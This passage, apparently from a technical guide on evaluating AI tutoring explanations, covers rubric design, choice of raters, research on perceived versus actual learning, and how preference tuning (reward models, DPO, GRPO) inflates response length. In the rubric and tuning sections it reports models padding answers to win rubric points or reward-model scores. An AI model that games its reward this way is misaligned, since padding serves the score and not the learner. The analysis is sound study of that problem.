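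All four annotators had at least a master's degree in computer science or language processing, and the paper does not describe them as teachers. Petukhova and Kochmar note that teachers with different philosophies, or students of different ages, might order the hierarchy differently. Even these annotators split three to one when comparing a reply that prompted the student to find an inconsistency with one that pointed to it directly. An assessor should ask several teachers of the relevant subject and age group to rank a few pairs before adopting the list.

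### How length gets into a rubric

If every criterion in a checklist can only add points, another correct sentence can raise a reply's score but never lower it, so the safest way to score well is to cover everything. This risk is greater when an expert derives the criteria from a full model answer, because each part of that answer can become a criterion.

TutorBench provides some evidence of this. Srinivasa and colleagues found that study mode, a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI designed for learning, scored 46.9%, compared with 55.3% for GPT-5 without study mode. They say study mode scored lower because it often gave part of an explanation and then stopped to ask the student a question, and because even its complete replies were more concise and met fewer criteria.

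Some of that loss was fair, because in one published example study mode told a student that an incorrect solution was sound. But explanation A also stops for the student to reply, as the specification for the fraction problem requires. A benchmark that scores a single reply can't give credit for what the tutor would have explained on the next turn. The two versions also ran under different conditions, because study mode was available only through OpenAI's website and did not accept the same instructions. The gap of about 8 points therefore does not measure length bias, but it shows that a concise tutor can lose points on a rubric that mostly rewards coverage.

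Scoring on fixed dimensions limits length bias, because a reply can earn full marks for guidance only once. In MRBench, replies from Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, averaged about 230 characters and were mostly poor, while those from expert human tutors averaged 85. Even Phi-3's replies were short for a chatbot, because Maurya and colleagues had told the models to write at most one sentence.

MRBench's dimensions would do little to discourage a very long reply. Suppose an assistant sent explanation A and then all of explanation B, about 300 words in total. Under Petukhova and Kochmar's weights, A alone would score about 4.53, losing a little for its neutral tone. The combined reply could score 4.43, because it would lose 0.125 for revealing the correct answer and gain 0.025 for thanking the student. The 250 extra words would not themselves lower the score.

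Another of their examples, in which a student has counted too many yolks in a carton of eggs, shows the same gap in the rubric. A 30-word reply scored 4.53 and a 10-word reply scored 2.03, but annotators preferred the shorter one because the longer one contained a confusing phrase. They also preferred the shorter reply in the order-of-operations example. Petukhova and Kochmar selected both cases to illustrate failures, so the cases don't show how often the weighted sum favours a longer reply that annotators like less.

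#### Criteria that counter length

A rubric can penalize irrelevant material. The LearnLM statements cover whether the tutor avoids irrelevant information, avoids unnecessary repetition, and gives responses of an appropriate length. The first two criteria are safer than the third because a rater who has to judge length directly may reward short replies. An item that names the irrelevant material is better still, such as "includes a method or advice that this student does not need for this problem".

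A criterion tied to the student's actual error gives less credit for general coverage. Almost any textbook passage would meet the criterion "Explains how to add fractions with different denominators," but only a reply to this student's error would meet "Explains why adding 4 and 8 to get 12 does not work."

The penalty for revealing the answer has to be large enough to affect the score noticeably. Under Petukhova and Kochmar's weights, giving away the correct answer lowers the score by less than 3% of the maximum. In TutorBench, the same behaviour can cancel out the credit for meeting a critical criterion. A large penalty could lead an assistant to withhold help from a student who is stuck, so the LearnLM categories also include a statement that the tutor "does not withhold information unproductively".

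### Scoring explanations A and B

Suppose an assessor first writes a six-item checklist from a complete solution, with one point for each item: saying that the pieces must be the same size, rewriting 3/4 as 6/8, showing how to find a common denominator, giving the answer 7/8, checking the answer, and offering advice for future problems. B meets all six and scores 100%, while A meets the first two and scores 33%.

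The assessor then starts again from the specification. The new rubric gives 5 points for each of the four things an explanation must contain and has two 5-point penalties. The table gives the scores under this rubric for A, for B, for A with the nine-word sentence that explains where the 6 in 6/8 comes from, and for A and B joined together.

| Criterion | Points | A (47 words) | A with missing step (56 words) | B (about 250 words) | A followed by B (about 300 words) |
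|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the student's mistake | +5 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Explains why it fails | +5 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Shows every step from 3/4 to 6/8 | +5 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Asks the student to do the last addition | +5 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Score without penalties** | | **75%** | **100%** | **25%** | **100%** |
| Gives the answer 7/8 | −5 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
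| Includes material this student does not need | −5 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Score with penalties** | | **75%** | **100%** | **−25%** | **50%** |

Targeting the student's error is enough to put A ahead of B. But without the penalties, the combined reply ties with the best explanation, even though it asks the student a question and then answers it. Training on those scores would not teach a model to leave out B's extra material. The penalties lower the combined reply's score to 50%.

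A gains 25 percentage points from the extra sentence, so the rubric does not simply favour short replies. A bare "7/8" would score −25%, the same as B, because it meets none of the positive criteria and gives away the answer.

These scores apply only to the student in the specification. For a student who wanted a full solution to revise from, the assessor would have to require 7/8 instead of penalizing it, and stop counting the list of multiples as unnecessary.

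## Choosing who rates the explanations

A developer can ask learners, crowd workers (people who do short paid tasks online), teachers or specialists in teaching to rate explanations, and the ratings often depend on which group the developer asks. Anyone who can read can check whether explanation B gives the answer 7/8. Judging whether B contains material this student does not need requires experience teaching such students. Only a student can show whether the step from 3/4 to 6/8 makes sense to someone who has never seen it.

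### Google's arena for learning

*Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* reports a two-stage study that Google ran in May 2025. In the first stage, 189 educators and teaching specialists played students. Each of the 49 scenarios gave them a topic, a learning goal, a personality and a plan for the conversation. They talked to one model and then another, without knowing which models they were, and then answered the question "In which conversation were you better able to achieve your learning goal?" This stage produced 2,666 conversations, paired into 1,333 match-ups.

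A pool of 206 educators and specialists then reviewed the conversations. About three of them assessed each match-up, for a total of 4,306 assessments. They filled in the 25-statement rubric, then chose which of the two tutors showed better tutoring and answered the question "Which tutor better helped the student achieve their learning goal?"

Educators playing the student ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT-4o (the model then running in the ChatGPT app) equal first for achieving the learning goal. The reviewers who read the same conversations put Gemini first. Excluding ties, they also judged Gemini the better tutor in 61% of its match-ups with ChatGPT-4o, 71% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 74% with OpenAI's o3 and 82% with an older version of GPT-4o. Newer models have since replaced all five, so the disagreement between the two groups of raters now matters more than the ranking.

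Google's explanation is that what students find helpful at the time often differs from good teaching. One educator wrote of ChatGPT-4o, "As a lazy student, I'd have loved it," but called it "not good at all!" as a tutor.

That is plausible, but the two stages differed in other ways. Some educators in the student role complained about Gemini's slow replies, and one reported a ten-minute wait. Reviewers read finished transcripts, so they did not have to wait. They had also just rated whether each tutor gave away answers too quickly, so that fault was probably on their minds when they chose. Some reviewers criticised tutors for ignoring the developer's instructions, which a student would not normally see.

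Google was also evaluating its own model. Hiding the models' names kept raters from favouring a brand, but Google chose the scenarios and the rubric, and had already built LearnLM's teaching abilities into Gemini. A rubric that rewards a certain style of teaching gives an advantage to a model trained for that style.

No real students took part. An educator playing a confused twelve-year-old usually knows the material, so they can only guess which sentence would confuse a real student.

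The comments include many complaints about exhaustive answers. Educators described "massive text dumps" from ChatGPT-4o and "massive walls of text" from o3. Google had Gemini summarise the comments, with letters in place of the models' names, and the summaries list wordiness and giving away answers as faults of all four rival models. Educators sometimes complained about the length of Gemini's replies too, but one English specialist called Gemini "basically perfect" and praised "how nuanced and detailed its responses were". Google did not report how long the responses were, so the results do not show how much length affected the choices.

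### Feeling taught and learning

An explanation that is easy to read can leave students feeling that they have learned more than they have. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) compared how much 149 students in introductory physics courses at Harvard felt they had learned with their test results. They randomly divided the students into two groups. In the class on static equilibrium, one group listened to a lecture while the other worked on problems together. The groups swapped methods for the class on fluids.

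Both groups had the same slides, handouts and solutions. In the lecture, the instructor solved each problem while the students filled in the answers. In the active class, students tried each problem in small groups before the instructor showed them the solution.

After each class, the students rated statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class" and then took a 12-question test. They rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower after the active class than after the lecture, but scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test. If both measures follow a bell curve, the average student after an active class would be at about the 68th percentile of the lecture group on the test and the 29th for feeling of learning.

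Deslauriers and colleagues think students mistook the smoothness of the lecture for learning. Of the 17 students they interviewed, 15 found the active classes disjointed compared with the lecture, and 14 spoke of frustration and confusion. Students who rated the instructor as more effective also felt they had learned more, but further interviews showed that they took "effective" to mean clear, organised and smooth. Some could imagine calling a teacher effective even if they had not learned much themselves.

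Explanation B resembles the lecture, since it works through the whole problem while the student follows along. A student might well feel better taught by B than by A, which stops and asks for the last step. The comparison is inexact because the active classes also ended each problem with a full solution. The test came straight after class, so it did not measure what students could do a week later.

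The same pattern appears outside Harvard. In a survey of college courses reported in *Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 77% of students in lecture-based classes felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 67.5% in classes with a lot of group activity. Ratings of teaching videos can also mislead. *Interaction Effects Between Learner Characteristics and Dialogue Format* (2026) cites two studies in which people rated conventionally made videos above AI-generated ones. In one, test scores did not differ significantly, and in the other, people remembered more from the AI-generated video.

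However, students do not always feel they learn less when they have to work harder. Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues ran a similar crossover experiment with 146 second-year medical students (*Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, 2024). The active session raised test scores by 0.27 standard deviations and the feeling of learning by 0.56. Boedeker and colleagues suggest that more advanced students may be better judges of their own learning.

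Their detailed results give some reason to doubt this. Students in the top half of the previous year's marks felt they learned 0.48 standard deviations more in the active session, but their test scores rose by only 0.05, which could easily be chance. Most of the improvement in scores came from the bottom half, but their feeling of learning did not rise significantly more than the top half's. Ratings were higher on average for the right method, but they did not show which students had benefited from it.

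### Judging long answers and empty ones

Crowd workers are quick to recruit, but they often have to rate explanations of subjects they don't know. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) tested how such readers respond to length. In the experiments that varied length, 179 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. Some questions were multiple-choice on academic subjects, and others were trivia.

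Participants saw long explanations, short ones, or just the answer with a statement of how sure the model was. The typical long explanation had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the typical short one had 24 to 34. The bare answers had about nine.

Participants were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with no explanation, and more confident still when the explanation was long. But longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this with the AUC, which is the probability that a person gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Participants reached 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, and the statistical analysis favoured the conclusion that there was no real difference.

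Choosing crowd workers who say they know the subject may not solve this. In the experiments with multiple-choice questions, participants who rated their own knowledge of a topic highly were not significantly better at spotting wrong answers. The finding is about trust in answers rather than teaching quality, but a rater who mistakes length for correctness could also mistake it for good teaching.

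Even a short explanation can satisfy people without teaching them. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 online participants to choose the best age for people to start claiming Social Security, the US state pension. Everyone practised on ten cases and saw the correct ages afterwards. One third also received useful explanations, one third received "placebic" ones, which sounded like explanations but added no information, and one third received none.

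For example, one placebic explanation was that filing at 70 would bring the person the most benefits in the long run. The useful explanation of the same case was that the person had a long lifespan and should file later to get larger monthly payments. In two of the three published pairs, the placebic explanation is longer.

All the participants then faced ten new cases without help:

| Explanations during practice | Average error on the test |
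|---|---|
| Useful | 2.52 years |
| None | 2.87 years |
| Placebic | 3.05 years |

The useful explanations led to significantly smaller errors than the placebic ones, but the difference between useful explanations and no explanation was not significant. When Shymanski and colleagues scored the test by the bonus money participants earned for accuracy, the useful explanations did better than both alternatives. But participants were equally satisfied with the AI agent whether its explanations were useful or placebic, and their ratings of how much the explanations helped did not differ significantly either.

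An earlier experiment on chess tactics had a similar result. Workers who received useful explanations solved test puzzles better than those who received placebic ones, but the two groups were about equally satisfied (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025, *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*).

In the pension experiment, how well survey answers tracked test errors depended on the wording of the questions. Enjoyment of the agent and satisfaction with its explanations were almost unrelated to test errors (a correlation of −0.07), while agreement with statements such as "The practice section prepared me well for the test section" was moderately correlated with them (−0.39). But participants answered after the test, which had shown them their error on each case, so many probably knew how well they had done. The moderate correlation therefore doesn't show that people can predict their own learning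 when asked the right question.

### What teachers can judge

Teachers can check the content of an explanation and compare it with mistakes they have seen in class. In *Partnering with AI* (2025), a study of feedback on student programs, teachers rated 55 of 60 AI responses as correct and the other five as partly correct. They agreed less about pedagogical soundness. Individual teachers' average ratings ranged from 3.20 to 4.61, partly because they disagreed about which technical terms were too advanced for students.

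More training for raters may not remove such differences. In *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?* (2026), which covers more than 20,000 essay drafts by English learners, some teachers reviewed their conflicting ratings, and each stood by their own and gave reasons. *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025) also found low agreement when educators compared human and AI tutors without knowing which was which. A developer who hires one teacher therefore risks training the assistant on that teacher's style.

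Teachers may be drawn to detail too. In *Evaluation of LLM-based Explanations for a Learning Analytics Dashboard* (2025), teachers compared explanations of students' progress written by a language model with ones written by a human teacher. They rated the performance of the model's explanations almost one standard deviation higher. The paper attributes this to the model's more extensive and detailed explanations and recommendations. This is weak evidence of length bias, because the sample was small and the teacher's explanations had flaws, but it is a reason not to assume that teachers are free of it.

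Teaching specialists can assess how a tutor handles a whole conversation, such as whether it gives less help as the student improves, but they may know less than a class teacher about what twelve-year-olds find hard in fractions. The arena pooled the two groups, so its results do not show whether they judge differently.

### What only learners can report

Learners' judgments still matter, despite the research on feeling and learning. Learners know whether they are lost, and an explanation they won't read teaches them nothing. *LLM-Generated Feedback Supports Learning If Learners Choose to Use It* (2025), a study of people training as tutors, concluded that the feedback helped when trainees chose to use it. A teacher who gives full marks to a 250-word explanation cannot know that most students would stop after the first paragraph.

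Learners also notice problems with content. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) reviews studies in which students liked the clarity and tone of AI feedback but also called it incomplete, unhelpful or lacking in new information. In the essay study, students could like or dislike each comment on their writing. Their reactions showed no significant overlap with teachers' ratings of the same comments, and the paper concludes that the two capture "fundamentally different constructs". However, few students reacted, and the most engaged students did so more often. A developer who averaged student reactions with teacher ratings would lose information about both.

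Learners can report their interest and frustration accurately yet misjudge how well an explanation teaches them. In *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), participants whose tutor used questions to guide them through their errors took longer but reported more interest and less frustration. Those ratings are useful because interested, less frustrated students are more likely to keep practising. Participants also rated explanations of the correct answer as more effective than the answer alone, yet the explanations did not reliably improve their learning.

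The Harvard students likewise reported their confusion accurately, but they wrongly concluded that it meant they were learning less. Developers should therefore ask learners what they experienced while reading, and use other evidence to judge how well the explanation taught them.

### Wording the question

The question should specify the learner and the aim so that raters all interpret "better" the same way: "This student adds the denominators when they differ. Which explanation would better prepare them to add 2/5 and 3/10 on their own next week?" Raters are still making a prediction, but they are all predicting the same outcome.

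Raters asked whether an explanation is "effective", "helpful" or "satisfying" may judge how smoothly it reads. More specific questions are easier to answer and more useful to a developer. For example, a teacher could mark the sentences in B that this student does not need, which would distinguish the list of multiples from the closing advice. A learner could mark the first sentence they did not understand.

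The order of questions matters too, because a rater who has just scored replies against a rubric will probably prefer the one that did well on it. The developer can check for this by asking half of the raters for their overall preference before they see the rubric, then comparing the two groups' preferences. Raters should also be able to answer "no difference", so that guesses aren't recorded as preferences.

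### What ratings cost

Steyvers and colleagues paid crowd workers about $12 an hour. Those who answered the multiple-choice questions received $8 for 40 questions, or 20 cents a question.

Collecting three ratings for each of 1,000 pairs of explanations would take 100 hours if each rating took two minutes. That would cost $1,200 at the crowd workers' rate of $12 an hour, or $4,000 if teachers charged $40 an hour. Rating whole conversations would cost more because they take longer to read. Google lists the expense of expert raters among the arena's main limitations.

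Cheap ratings can also turn out to be unusable. In the chess experiment, Shymanski and colleagues discarded 163 of 371 attempts at the test puzzles because the workers had not finished them, had taken too long or had made too many mistakes. A developer can save more money by giving crowd workers only the questions they can answer and giving teachers the rest.

### Dividing the questions among raters

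The division of rating work below is for the fraction problem. Learners, particularly children, are the hardest raters to recruit, so it makes sense to show them only explanations that teachers have already checked.

| Rater | Questions to ask | Do not rely on them to judge |
|---|---|---|
| **Learners who make this mistake** | Did you read to the end? Which sentence first lost you? What would you write next? | How much they have learned; which explanation teaches better |
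| **Crowd workers** | Does the reply give the answer 7/8? Does it ask the student to do the last addition? | Whether unfamiliar material is correct; whether an explanation suits a novice |
| **Teachers of this subject and age group** | Is everything correct? Does the reply address the mistake behind 4/12? Which sentences does this student not need? | Whether students will read it; exactly where they will get lost |
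| **Specialists in teaching** | Over the whole conversation, did the tutor leave the student the steps they could do, and give more help when they were stuck? | What a particular child already knows |

None of these groups can tell whether the student will be able to add 2/5 and 3/10 next week; finding that out requires a test with real students.

The developer can use disagreements between groups to find what to fix. Suppose teachers prefer A, but several students stop reading at "3/4 becomes 6/8". If the developer switched to B, those students would get the answer, but the developer wouldn't learn what confused them. Adding the nine-word sentence about where the 6 comes from would clear up the students' confusion and keep what the teachers liked.

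## Finding length bias in preference data and in the tuned model

Once raters have compared the explanations, the developer can check how closely their choices follow length. The tuned model needs a separate check, because a length bias that is barely visible in the data can become obvious after training.

### Why raters choose longer explanations

Sometimes the longer explanation is better. The nine-word sentence about where the 6 comes from makes explanation A more useful to a novice, so a teacher who prefers the longer version is judging correctly.

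Raters can also mistake length for effort or knowledge. Steyvers and colleagues found that people trusted answers more when the explanations were longer, although the extra length did not help them spot wrong answers. A rater comparing A with B may likewise feel that the writer of B took more trouble. In *compar:IA*, Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) describe a French government website where the public compares chatbots. They warn that voters may favour longer, more confident or more conversational answers even when the information is no better.

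Such impressions have more influence when people read in a hurry. Someone who reads 240 words a minute needs about 75 seconds to read A and B, and a volunteer may not spend that long. Termignon and colleagues think some of their voters do not read both answers carefully and go by length, tone or formatting instead, though they did not measure how many. Their data are relevant to tutoring because schools and universities use the site widely, and education is the second most common topic of its prompts.

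Preference data can also be skewed toward longer responses before any rater sees it, because when two responses come from different models, the stronger model may also be the wordier one. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that average output length on benchmark questions grows by a factor of about 2.2 a year, and about five for reasoning models. If a developer pairs a new model with an old one, the new model's response will often be both longer and better, so a rater who ignored length would still choose the longer response most of the time.

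### Counting how often the longer response wins

The simplest test is to exclude pairs of equal length and count how often the longer response won. If choices had nothing to do with length, the share would be close to 50%. With 1,000 pairs, it would usually fall between 47% and 53%. With 100 pairs, the range is about 40% to 60%, which is too wide to detect most of the skews below.

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) ran this count on three datasets in *A Long Way to Go*. The longer response won 55.7% of the pairs in WebGPT, where human raters compared answers to open-ended questions. It won 59.6% in Stack, which uses upvotes to rank answers on technical forums, and 63.1% in RLCD, a set of chatbot conversations. The RLCD skew, the largest of the three, came entirely from how the pairs were made, because no rater chose between the responses. A program generated the two responses in each pair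 from different prompts, for example by telling the model to be unhelpful in one of them, and labelled the responses according to their prompts.

Reward models can show a similar skew when they choose the preferred responses. For *PIKA* (2025), a synthetic training dataset, a reward model chose the best of five responses to each of 5,000 prompts. The chosen responses were only 7.5% longer on average than the rejected ones, and *PIKA* concludes that length was not the main factor. But the model chose the longest response for 30.8% of prompts, about one and a half times the 20% expected by chance.

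*Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) finds a smaller effect in HH-RLHF, a set of about 169,000 pairs of chatbot responses that Anthropic collected to train models to be helpful and harmless. The preferred response was 2.87 words longer on average, and in most pairs the two were almost the same length. Oprea and Bâra call the bias "consistent but modest". When they gave reward models extra information alongside the text, adding length raised the best model's AUC from 0.74 to 0.77, while adding a toxicity score raised it to 0.80.

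An average this close to zero can hide opposite preferences about length. Raters may want a full answer to an ordinary question and a short refusal to a dangerous one, and in a dataset that mixes both kinds of prompt, these preferences would partly cancel out. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model only on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, its scores tended to fall as responses got longer, with a correlation of about −0.3. The developer of a tutor should therefore measure length bias separately for each kind of request, such as hints, corrections of mistakes and full solutions.

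### Longer winners that were no better

A share above 50% doesn't show whether raters chose the longer response because of its length. In *JudgmentBench*, the better output was almost always the longer one. The researchers later made the better output the shorter one and asked some of the same people to judge again. In these judges' original comparisons, the better output had won 20.3 percentage points more often than an even split. *JudgmentBench* attributes 13.3 of those points to length and the other 7.0 to the remaining differences between the outputs.

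About two-thirds of the advantage was therefore associated with length, but the estimate is imprecise. The 95% interval for this portion runs from 5.7 to 20.5 points, and it may include the effect of useful content lost when the researchers shortened the better output.

Another approach is to have raters score both responses on the quality that matters, as well as choose between them. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) did this with medical answers from 13 language models. More than 736 clinicians made 26,804 comparisons, and the answers they preferred were systematically longer.

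Elhassan and colleagues could check the choice against the same clinician's safety scores for about 5,160 of the comparisons. The clinician had rated the preferred answer safer in 54% of them and no safer in the other 46%. The choices therefore carried some information about safety, but a developer who assumed the preferred answer was always safer would often be wrong.

Clinicians also found a serious accuracy problem more often in long answers (49.6% of ratings) than in short ones (24.1%). Length may not have caused the errors, because hard cases can produce answers that are both longer and worse. Accuracy failures also rose with the length of the case description, from 23.7% to 38.7%, and the models did not all answer the same cases.

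The developer of an AI tutor can use the same method by asking teachers whether each explanation addresses the student's mistake, then counting how often the longer explanation won without doing better on that question. If B beat A, the count would include that pair, because B won without addressing the mistake.

### How tuning enlarges a slight skew

Most later work on length in preference tuning starts from the study by Singhal and colleagues. They trained a reward model on each of their three datasets, then used proximal policy optimization to tune language models with about seven billion parameters. Lengths are in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes.

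| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pairs in which the longer response won** | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| **Correlation between length and the reward model's score** | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| **Average length before and after tuning** | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| **Share of the reward gain independent of length** | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| **Wins over the starting model, learned reward** | 58% | 58% | 63% |
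| **Wins over the starting model, reward for length alone** | 56% | 59% | 64% |

Length bias first grows in the reward model. WebGPT's raters chose the longer answer only slightly more often than the shorter one, yet the reward model's scores closely tracked length when it ranked eight responses to the same prompt. Singhal and colleagues traced this to how the model learned. It had low confidence on most training pairs, and where its confidence was high, it mostly favored the longer answer, including in most of the pairs it got wrong. A reward model can learn to favor length from a few thousand comparisons much more easily than it can learn why a teacher liked A's closing question.

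Optimisation then enlarges the skew again. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 55.7% chance of winning corresponds to a reward gap of 0.23. Singhal and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.04, so if two responses started out equally likely, the ideal policy would produce the higher-scoring one $e^{0.23/0.04}$ (roughly 300) times as often. Real training stops well short of that, but average length on WebGPT still more than doubled.

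#### Comparing responses of similar length

Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the improvement in reward came from length by grouping responses into bands 20 tokens wide and comparing rewards within each band before and after tuning. If short explanations always score 0 and long ones always score 1, tuning that raises the share of long explanations from 20% to 80% raises the average reward from 0.2 to 0.8. The gain within each band is still zero, because neither the short nor the long explanations have improved.

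On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82, but only 0.02 of that came from higher rewards within length bands, which gives the 2% in the table. This comparison is weak because responses before and after tuning had few lengths in common. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the training with a larger penalty for moving away from the starting model, which kept the average response at 120 tokens. Higher rewards within bands then made up 15% of the gain, so length still accounted for most of it.

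On Stack, about half of the gain was independent of length. The starting model's answers were already close to the maximum length, so tuning had less room to lengthen them. Technical questions may also give a reward model clearer signs of quality.

#### Rewarding length alone

In another experiment, Singhal and colleagues discarded the learned reward and used

$$R(y)=1-\left|\frac{|y|}{L}-1\right|$$

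where $|y|$ is the response's length in tokens and $L$ is a target length. For WebGPT the target was 156 tokens. A response of that length scores 1, and one half as long scores 0.5, whatever it says. The model tuned on this score beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for the model tuned on the learned reward. On the other two datasets the length score did slightly better than the learned reward.

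The judges, which were language models standing in for people, may well have favoured length, but extra length alone was not enough to win. The WebGPT model tuned on length alone averaged 118 tokens, compared with 230 for the model tuned on the learned reward. When Singhal and colleagues instead took the longest of eight responses from the untuned model, the average was 141 tokens and the win rate was 48%. They suggest that the penalty for moving away from the starting model discouraged repetitive filler, so the length-tuned model had to reach the target by being more descriptive. The experiment mainly shows that the learned reward added little to a crude length target.

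Two of their published examples show why a developer has to read the longer answers. When asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the untuned WebGPT model gave one sentence about muscle memory. The tuned model gave seven sentences, which added safety concerns, medical conditions and medication, and concluded that it was "mostly a matter of choice and comfort". Most of the extra material was padding. When asked which mixture a magnet can separate, the untuned model answered paper and plastic cups. The tuned model correctly answered iron and aluminium nails and discussed the other options. Its longer answer was better, even though it wrongly stated that sand and salt have similar structures.

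### Newer models

Park and colleagues later confirmed that tuning can lengthen responses far more than the data would suggest. Preferred responses in HH-RLHF averaged 79.6 tokens, and rejected ones averaged 75.7. When they tuned a model on these pairs with DPO, its responses became almost twice as long as the starting model's within the first tenth of a pass through the data. Its win rate peaked at about that point, and further training only made the responses longer.

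Length bias can also appear when the reward comes from a rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), average response length grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training. Longer responses met more of the criteria that require something to be present, but length had almost no relation to criteria that require something to be absent. These results are only correlations, but they fit the concern that a checklist that can only add points rewards covering everything. Longer responses also contain more claims, any of which may be wrong.

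The reward model behind *PIKA* seems to give scores that are less closely related to length than those of the models Singhal and colleagues trained. *PIKA* reports a correlation of 0.31 between length and reward, compared with 0.55 to 0.72 for Singhal and colleagues' models. However, *PIKA* calculated its correlation across different prompts, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

Some newer language models don't write longer responses after preference tuning. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, applied DPO to two models using the same preference data. Tulu2-13B's responses grew from 262 tokens to 372, but those of Llama3-8B-Instruct barely changed, from 421 to 422. Lu and colleagues think Llama's response length was stable because Meta had already tuned the model in several stages, including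 DPO.

Llama was also the wordier of the two from the start. A developer who compared it only before and after their own training would find no change, even if Meta's earlier tuning had made it too wordy. The developer of a tutor should therefore also compare the model's responses with explanations that teachers consider the right length.

### Why DPO is sensitive to length

The policy produces a response one token at a time, so the response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and DPO's implied reward becomes

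$$\beta\log\rho(y)=\beta\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. Each token adds its own log-ratio, which is positive if tuning has made that token more likely and negative if tuning has made it less likely. Lu and colleagues argue that this sum gives DPO a dependence on length in addition to any bias in the data.

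Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and every token in two explanations has a log-ratio of 0.02, which means tuning has made each token about 2% more likely.

| | 50 tokens | 250 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| **Sum of log-ratios** | 1 | 5 |
| **Implied reward** | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| **How much more likely the whole response has become** | 2.7 times | 148 times |

The gap in implied reward is 0.4, so under DPO's preference model a rater would prefer the longer explanation with probability $\sigma(0.4)$, or about 60%. This happens even though tuning has favoured the tokens of both explanations equally.

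The sum can also favour the shorter explanation. If the log-ratio were −0.02 per token, the longer explanation would score −0.5 and the shorter one −0.1, and the implied preference for the longer one would be 40%. Summing amplifies any positive or negative tendency in the per-token log-ratios. If raters have slightly favoured the phrases that fill long answers, such as "It's also worth noting", a response with more of those phrases gets more reward.

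DPO gives a pair less weight as the reward gap in favour of the preferred response grows. In the example, the weight is 0.4 if the rater chose the longer explanation and 0.6 if the rater chose the shorter one, so the weighting works against length. Lu and colleagues argue the opposite, that a pair counts for more in the update when the preferred response is the longer one, because its reward is overestimated. The bias towards length has to come from the rest of the update, which adds up a separate term for every token. A preferred response of 250 tokens contributes five times as many terms as one of 50.

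Their experiments do show that relative length affects the result. They took two sets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset. The preferred response was always longer in one set and always shorter in the other. A model tuned on the set with longer preferred responses averaged 51.0 on five general benchmarks, while one tuned on the set with shorter preferred responses averaged 40.6, well below the starting model's 49.7.

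Any method might teach the model to answer too briefly if the shorter response is always the preferred one, which could explain part of that drop. But when Lu and colleagues counted the same number of tokens from both responses, the score on the same pairs recovered to 49.7, so much of the drop probably came from the way DPO sums over tokens.

Park and colleagues found that this bias can fail to show up in the training data. They calculated DPO's implied reward for the responses in the dataset and found little or no relation to length. But length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in reward for responses that the tuned model wrote. Those responses were much longer than most of what the raters had seen, so the model had no comparisons from which to learn when to stop.

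### Dividing by length in GRPO

GRPO can introduce a length bias even if its reward is perfectly fair. The standard version divides each response's contribution to the loss by its length. If $A_i$ is the response's advantage, meaning its score relative to the rest of its group, each token receives a push of roughly

$$\frac{A_i}{|y_i|}$$

Suppose two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1. Each token in a 50-token answer gets a push of −0.02, while each token in a 250-token answer gets only −0.004, so training discourages the tokens of the long answer less. For right answers with an advantage of +1, the pushes are +0.02 and +0.004, which favours the short answer. A model may therefore drift towards shorter answers if it is usually right and longer ones if it is often wrong.

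*Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) credits Liu and colleagues with identifying the bias. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found the same pattern in a simpler training method that also spreads each response's score over its tokens. Models trained on both right and wrong answers wrote longer responses than models trained only on right ones. The paper notes that researchers often interpret the extra length as a sign that a model is learning to reason.

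The effect may be small in practice. *R²PO* (2026) measured answers to 100 school mathematics problems early in GRPO training. Wrong answers grew from 281 to 295 tokens on average, while right answers stayed at 212. Wrong answers were already longer before training, probably because harder problems need more working, so only the growth could be due to GRPO. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) also describes the effect as minor in GRPO, because the contributions of good and bad responses roughly balance. It reports a stronger effect in GSPO, a related algorithm, where training tends to make responses shorter.

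According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), the length bias comes from how GRPO averages the loss, not from using answer checks as the reward. It can therefore also affect a tutor trained on a reward model's scores. GRPO would penalize a long, confusing explanation less per token than a short one with the same low score. But if the reward model gives longer explanations higher scores, the long explanation may score above average, and GRPO will reinforce it. Developers need to check both the reward model's scores and the loss for length bias.

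### Signs of length bias in a tuned tutor

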